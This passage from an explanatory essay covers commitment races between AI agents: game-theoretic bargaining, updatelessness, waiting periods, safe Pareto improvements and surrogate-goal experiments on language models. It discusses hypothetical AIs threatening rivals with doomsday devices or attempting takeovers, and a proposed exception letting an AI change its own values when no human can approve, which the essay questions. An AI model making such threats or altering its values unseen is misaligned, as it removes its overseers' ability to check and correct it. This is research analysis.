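Soto has a more general reply to the idea that a superintelligence would find a way. Some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, have a fixed difficulty, so an AI that keeps improving will eventually manage them. But beating a copy of itself doesn't get easier, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. Greater intelligence helps agents find ways to cooperate, but it also helps each of them find ways to get a larger share. The first effect might be stronger, but we can't conclude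 that just from the agents being intelligent.

Adding exceptions to their commitments may not let the agents avoid the fight. If A promises to lower its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible, a rival that can read this promise does better by demanding more from A. Kokotajlo also warns that it takes a long time to think of all the right exceptions. Meanwhile, the agent might realize that a certain type of rival will threaten it whatever it does, and if it is a coward, it would then make an exception for that rival.

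### Refusing to reward demands

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get caught in commitment races. His remedy, which he also proposed for dealing with Proposers in the Ultimatum Game, is to accept unfair demands just rarely enough that making them is unprofitable, however early the other player committed to them. He is also suspicious of any argument that the agent with less computing power should win.

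Kokotajlo agrees that a rational agent would probably handle demands well. Such an agent isn't a consequentialist in his sense, since it sometimes turns down money because of how the offer came about. But he isn't confident that people will build such AIs. The standard accounts of rationality are CDT, EDT and conventional game theory, and a young AI might adopt one from its environment. By the time it could change itself into something better, it might already be thinking about commitment races and feel pressure to bind itself.

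Yudkowsky's policy also wastes value when both agents use it but disagree about what is fair. Suppose a coin toss decides whether A or B makes a single offer. If A offers the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, B accepts just under 75% of the time, which keeps A's average below 5. If B offers an equal split, A accepts just under two thirds of the time, which keeps B's average below 3.33. Overall, A gets about 4.17 and B about 2.92. This is much better than a war, but both agents do worse than they would under either rule.

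Soto pointed out that an opponent could make a more sophisticated demand by checking what the other agent considers fair and punishing it for having the wrong standard. This would give the agent an incentive to adopt the opponent's standard. Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse to give in to such an opponent, which would then gain nothing from being more sophisticated. Soto answered that the agent who refuses loses money too. An agent that never gives in makes threats unprofitable, but it can still be hurt by an opponent that committed to a threat because it believed most agents would give in.

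Dai has been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 and isn't sure that there is a good solution, even in theory. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer in one game into a general decision theory. He also thinks everyone may simply have to race as cleverly as they can. Kokotajlo is more optimistic. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare. That is because governments suppress it, and he expects AIs to be better than people at organizing themselves. Dai doubts this, because an AI that learns from people or defers to them might be no better at handling threats than they are.

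### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that agents have plenty of time to think before they commit. An agent has to commit before it simulates other agents closely enough to read their commitments, and before it has thought so much that no other agent has the computing power to simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, so a sensible agent can think carefully, commit to taking about half, and only then look at what the others have done.

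The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two commitments overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie and leaves 49% for the other. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, then destroys a further 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side ends up with x% of the pie, where x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x = 47. The second penalty is there because a side would otherwise lose nothing by demanding 70%, since it would get 70% from a timid opponent and still get 49% from a firm one.

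The penalties grow quickly. If both sides demand 60%, each is left with only 20%. Applied to A and B, who demand two thirds and one half, the rule destroys half of the total:

| How A and B deal with the clash | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| All-out war | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties from the 2025 post | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Yudkowsky's policy, with a coin toss to decide who offers | 4.17 | 2.92 |
| Both accept the Nash solution | 5 | 5 |
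| Both accept the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 | 3.33 |

On 13 April, a day after publishing the post, its author was less confident and gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough for the opponent to influence the agent. On 16 April the author announced a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw is that an agent might reasonably make an exception for opponents who bound themselves to an ultimatum before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to these opponents avoids a fight and can't encourage them, since they would have made the ultimatum anyway. But if agents make this exception, opponents benefit from binding themselves early and in ignorance, which is the behaviour the post had tried to rule out.

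A commenter suggested that refusing an ultimatum still punishes the earlier decision to make it. The author thought this might be right, but it requires the refusal to influence a much simpler agent that can't simulate the one refusing. The author now claims only that the penalties might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### Does being updateless solve the problem?

In 2024 Soto replied to people who expected superintelligences to avoid these problems by being updateless. Suppose Alice and Bob are both updateless, and each starts out 95% sure that the other will wait and then swerve. By the earlier calculation, the best policy for each is to drive straight whatever it learns. They crash, although each followed the best policy given its starting beliefs. Being updateless keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans, but doesn't make those plans compatible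 with another agent's.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can always respond in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide whether the agent's action should depend on what the other agent does. Making it depend on the other agent lets the agent avoid a crash but also lets it be exploited, while ignoring the other agent prevents exploitation but risks a crash. Agents with different starting beliefs will make this decision differently. An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then choosing which information to use, because its choice would depend on what it had learned.

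One commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but not about what they calculate, so that thinking clearly would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto replied that some agents might not adopt this policy and could exploit those that did. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they would easily avoid commitment races. Even so, he expected nearly all thinking to be safe in practice.

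### How far the games apply

In Chicken, simple arithmetic shows why each side has an incentive to commit early, but the disaster also requires that neither can back down later. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, analyses bargainers who can abandon a demand if they accept a penalty. They either agree immediately or make incompatible demands and reach agreement after a delay and concessions that carry the penalty. If AIs could abandon their commitments too, A and B might lose time and resources but needn't fight forever.

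The two sides must also be fairly evenly matched. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a threat is only as persuasive as the harm the threatener can do, so a much stronger AI has little to fear from a weaker one. Kokotajlo accepted that one AI might get so far ahead on Earth that bargaining would hardly matter there, though it could still matter in acausal trade.

DiGiovanni's 2026 model is more realistic than Chicken in some ways. Agents can make partial commitments as they learn about each other, and they don't necessarily form accurate beliefs about what the other will do. But the model includes only two agents, whose commitments are always fully credible, and it leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, so it can't show how often real AIs would get into commitment races. Nobody has estimated this. Kokotajlo himself said he wasn't certain the problem was big.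 DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks many people are too confident in their reasons for expecting this.

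## Ways to keep the decision theory open to correction

If nobody finishes a decision theory before powerful AI arrives, designers could still try to make an early mistake survivable. They could restrict what the AI thinks about, have it consult people, leave its commitments open to revision, or make conflict less destructive when commitments clash.

### Keeping the task small

Yudkowsky proposes that a CDT agent think only about things near it in space, time and probability. These limits steer it away from problems that CDT handles badly. An AI that never thinks about distant regions won't face questions about acausal trade. If it plans only a few months ahead, it has little reason to make binding commitments against AIs that nobody has built yet.

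Ignoring outcomes below a set probability protects an AI from far-fetched threats. Suppose someone demands $100 and threatens to cause a $1 trillion loss otherwise. If the AI gives the threat a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, its expected loss from refusing is $1,000, so a CDT agent pays. An AI that ignores anything less likely than one in a million keeps its money. But it would also ignore a one-in-ten-million chance that its own plan will kill everyone.

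Yudkowsky wanted to restrict self-modification so that the AI would keep its other limits. The restriction also stops the AI from turning itself into son-of-CDT, which has a permanent cutoff. After the task is finished, people can replace the AI with one that follows a better theory.

However, Yudkowsky's intended task was to stop an unaligned AI from destroying the world a few months later. That AI and its developers would be nearby, likely to exist and interested in predicting their opponent, and the limits would do nothing about them. A CDT agent that expected a rival to scan its code would also have a good causal reason to rewrite itself, so the restriction would have to hold even when the agent judged it worthwhile to break it.

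### Asking people about disputed choices

The participant who compared decision theory to values suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible", meaning open to correction about how they choose. Such an AI would avoid actions that rely on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help people work out their own views. The participant had no opinion on whether this would work better for decision theories than for values.

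The AI could work out what CDT, EDT and LDT each recommend, and act alone only when they agree. The three theories agree about most everyday choices, and about installing a one-boxing program before an 8am scan. They disagree if the predictor already scanned the AI at 6am, so in that case the AI would ask its makers.

This works only if the AI can tell that a choice is disputed and has time to ask. In the virus case, the AI has one day to pay $100 million. If its makers are still arguing when the day ends, it has refused. A rival could set a short deadline for this reason. A rival who knows that the AI defers to its makers can also try to predict the makers, and if they usually pay in a crisis, so does the AI. The makers could choose a default response to threats in advance, but they would need some decision theory to choose it.

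### Commitments that can take in new ideas

An agent that commits early may be wrong about how common some type of rival is, or may never have thought of that type. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that such an agent should work out which policy it ought to have chosen at the start, given everything it has now thought of. The paper calls an agent that ignores the new idea "closed-minded".

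Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives straight, −1 if she swerves after he drives straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent drives straight only if he foresees that she will swerve. Alice therefore plans to drive straight whatever he does, and expects him to swerve. Only when he drives straight does she first consider that some opponents might be "crazy" and drive straight whatever they predict.

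An open-minded Alice now asks how likely she should have thought crazy opponents were before the game began. She assigns new starting probabilities to a longer list of possibilities, then follows the policy that looks best under them. This differs from ordinary updating because she doesn't count her opponent's move as evidence about his type.

| Alice's policy on seeing him drive straight | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Average if 5% are crazy | Average if 50% are crazy |
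|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drive straight anyway** | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| **Swerve** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She swerves if she thinks she should have put the chance of a crazy opponent above 10%. But a normal opponent can foresee this and drive straight to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then loses a point because of her open-mindedness.

Macé and colleagues also describe a version of Alice that refuses to revise its policy whenever revising would let someone exploit it like this. This version crashes into crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues show that no version can always avoid such exploitation and also follow the policy that looks best by its revised starting beliefs. They prefer the version that sometimes gets exploited.

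An open-minded agent might want to lock in its policy because reconsidering takes too much computation, or because it distrusts the beliefs it may later acquire. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. In a commitment race, this would push agents towards closed-mindedness.

DiGiovanni points out that agents can discover better principles as well as new hypotheses. He imagines an AI that commits itself to doing whatever a "maximally wise" version of its starting self would have wanted. It defines "maximally wise" in terms of its current hypotheses, principles for setting prior probabilities, and picture of what exists. Later it stops fully accepting Bayesian reasoning and no longer thinks in terms of priors. Its commitment still requires it to choose as a Bayesian would, so it has accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

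DiGiovanni would let the AI adopt any change that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, but he says it isn't obvious how to define that version. The AI repeats the Bayesian's mistake if the definition is too narrow, while any drift in its thinking could count as wisdom if the definition is too loose.

A related question is how much an updateless agent should learn from evidence. Suppose the man in counterfactual mugging returns every week to ask for another $100, always citing the same coin toss. An agent that still gives heads and tails equal weight pays him every time. Demski's *Geometric UDT* proposes treating the hypotheses in an agent's prior like parties to a Nash bargain. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback, which is what it would do if it updated normally.

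### A waiting period

Drivers in the game of Chicken can crash because each commits before seeing the other's commitment. One proposal would have AIs register their commitments on a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body, and make each one binding only after a fixed delay.

Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, driving straight while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20. The delay is one minute.

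1. Alice registers a commitment to drive straight. A second later Bob does the same, before he has seen hers.
2. The system tells them both that Alice was first.
3. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Only Bob, who came second, may make his decision depend on the other driver's. He chooses to withdraw if Alice doesn't.
4. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob withdraws his and swerves.

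The decisions have to be secret because the delay gives agents new reasons to race each other. If an agent could end its waiting period early or prove what it had decided, it would gain by doing so before its rival. The protocol therefore fixes the length of the delay and lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. Submitting a sealed decision quickly might still suggest that the agent won't withdraw, so the system may also have to refuse decisions that come too early.

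Under these rules, agents can still race to register first. They could also cheat by announcing a decision and paying a trusted intermediary to submit it, or by binding themselves outside the system. The second method is harder to prevent, because an AI that can edit its own code can bind itself without anyone else's register.

The delay gives the drivers time to find a better deal. Bob could offer to stop if Alice does, to admit that she is tougher and to pay her 1 point. He would get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. An extra rule lets Alice withdraw on condition that Bob keeps his promise. But a minute is only long enough to notice that two commitments clash. Discovering that one's decision theory is wrong might take years, and few rivals would agree to leave their commitments unsettled for that long.

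### Making conflict cheaper

Two AIs that can't agree on what is fair may still agree that a war would be wasteful. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and can leave some better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

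Making conflict less harmful can also make it more likely. The first and last columns of payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). The middle column changes only the payoffs for a crash.

| | Original Chicken | Milder crash only | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both drive straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **Only A drives straight** | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
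| **Only B drives straight** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Driving straight is better if the other's chance of doing so is below** | 1/6 | 2/5 | 1/6 |

If the crash were made milder and nothing else changed, each driver would have reason to take more risks. The SPI avoids this by moving every payoff halfway towards 5. This halves the differences between a driver's options, so neither driver has a reason to play differently, and no outcome is worse than before.

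The extra points come from an action B would never normally choose, "conceding", which gives A 8 points and B nothing. The drivers agree to play the game with symbolic moves and then take the real actions assigned to the result. If only A "drives straight", B concedes and A pays B 3 points. If both do, a random draw leaves a 5/12 chance of a real crash. This works only where there are unused gains to share. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments substantially increased both how often SPIs existed and how large their gains were.

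### When each side would agree

The parties can also keep their demands and change only what happens if those demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AIs, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause committing it to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices if their demands clash and the other has a matching clause. Each would act as it originally planned against a rival without the clause.

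DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each party expects to do at least as well if it adds some clause of this kind. They also proved a minimum for what each party gets. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If both insist on their favourite, there is no meeting and each gets 0. With the right fallback offers, each gets at least 1, which is what it would have got by giving in completely. Such an offer doesn't reward stubbornness, since the other side gets no more from it than it would have got by giving in.

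The proof of this minimum assumes that:

- the parties choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other's code
- each party is certain that a rival who doesn't renegotiate with it will treat it no differently for having been willing to
- each is certain that a rival will respond to its added fallback offers, if at all, only by adding similar offers
- they share a rule for choosing among outcomes that both accept, and adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never makes the rule's choice worse for anyone

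AIs in a commitment race may not choose independently, because one may see or predict what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument doesn't seem to require independent choices, but it still has to check this. The assumptions about beliefs could fail if rivals respond to crude signs, such as whether an AI uses SPIs at all. The published algorithm offers its fallback even to rivals who bargain harder because of it, which invites exploitation. The center thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it.

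An AI might also raise its original demand because it knows that a clash will do little damage. The agenda describes two safeguards. "Participation independence" requires the AI to demand what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't joined the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side wouldn't join, satisfies the first condition and violates the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

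### Surrogate goals and tests of current models

A surrogate goal redirects threats towards something harmless. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob's business leaves the local market. Bob can give his AI agent a new goal, preventing Alice from burning $100, and give that goal the same weight as preventing the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the $100 instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

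Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this on language models with 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted the models to give in equally often to both. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning or a three-step method. In the three-step method, a model detects the money-burning threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and then answers the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This method had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

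Developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human, and says this would add minimal risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, since the exception would let an AI change its own values when nobody can check.

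The center plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It also wants to know whether models fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, and whether they make high-stakes decisions without first using the available time and tools to learn more. The tests will begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. The center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of cases and is unsure how much these failures will reveal about future AIs. In its experience so far, models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial background material.

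The Center on Long-Term Risk has published a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make commitments, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. DiGiovanni's (2026) guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for further tests and gives his rough sense of what should count as clearly bad behaviour. The center warns that a crude fix for such failures could also delay commitments that make SPIs possible, so developers would need a firmer standard before training against them.

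### What designers still have to decide

SPIs depend on what an AI would have demanded in other circumstances. In the simplest case, this is easy to check, because the new program contains the original one and anyone can read what the original demands. It is much harder to say what the AI would have chosen as its original program if it had never expected an SPI. DiGiovanni notes that specifying this raises the problem of reasoning about logically impossible worlds, which FDT hasn't solved either.

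The other proposals also require judgements about decision theory. Someone has to decide which topics are too dangerous for a CDT agent, what an AI should do if a deadline passes before its makers answer, and which changes of mind count as becoming wiser. A waiting period helps only if its designers anticipated the races it creates.

These judgements require much less than a full solution, which would determine what to do in every situation. Designers can make them without settling how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, and two AIs can replace a war with a lottery without agreeing on a fair division. Designers need something closer to the understanding Yudkowsky wanted from anyone building a CDT agent, which is enough to recognise where the theories disagree and which choices the AI couldn't undo. They need it before the AI starts making binding commitments, partly because a surrogate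 goal may work only if the AI adopts it before making any others.
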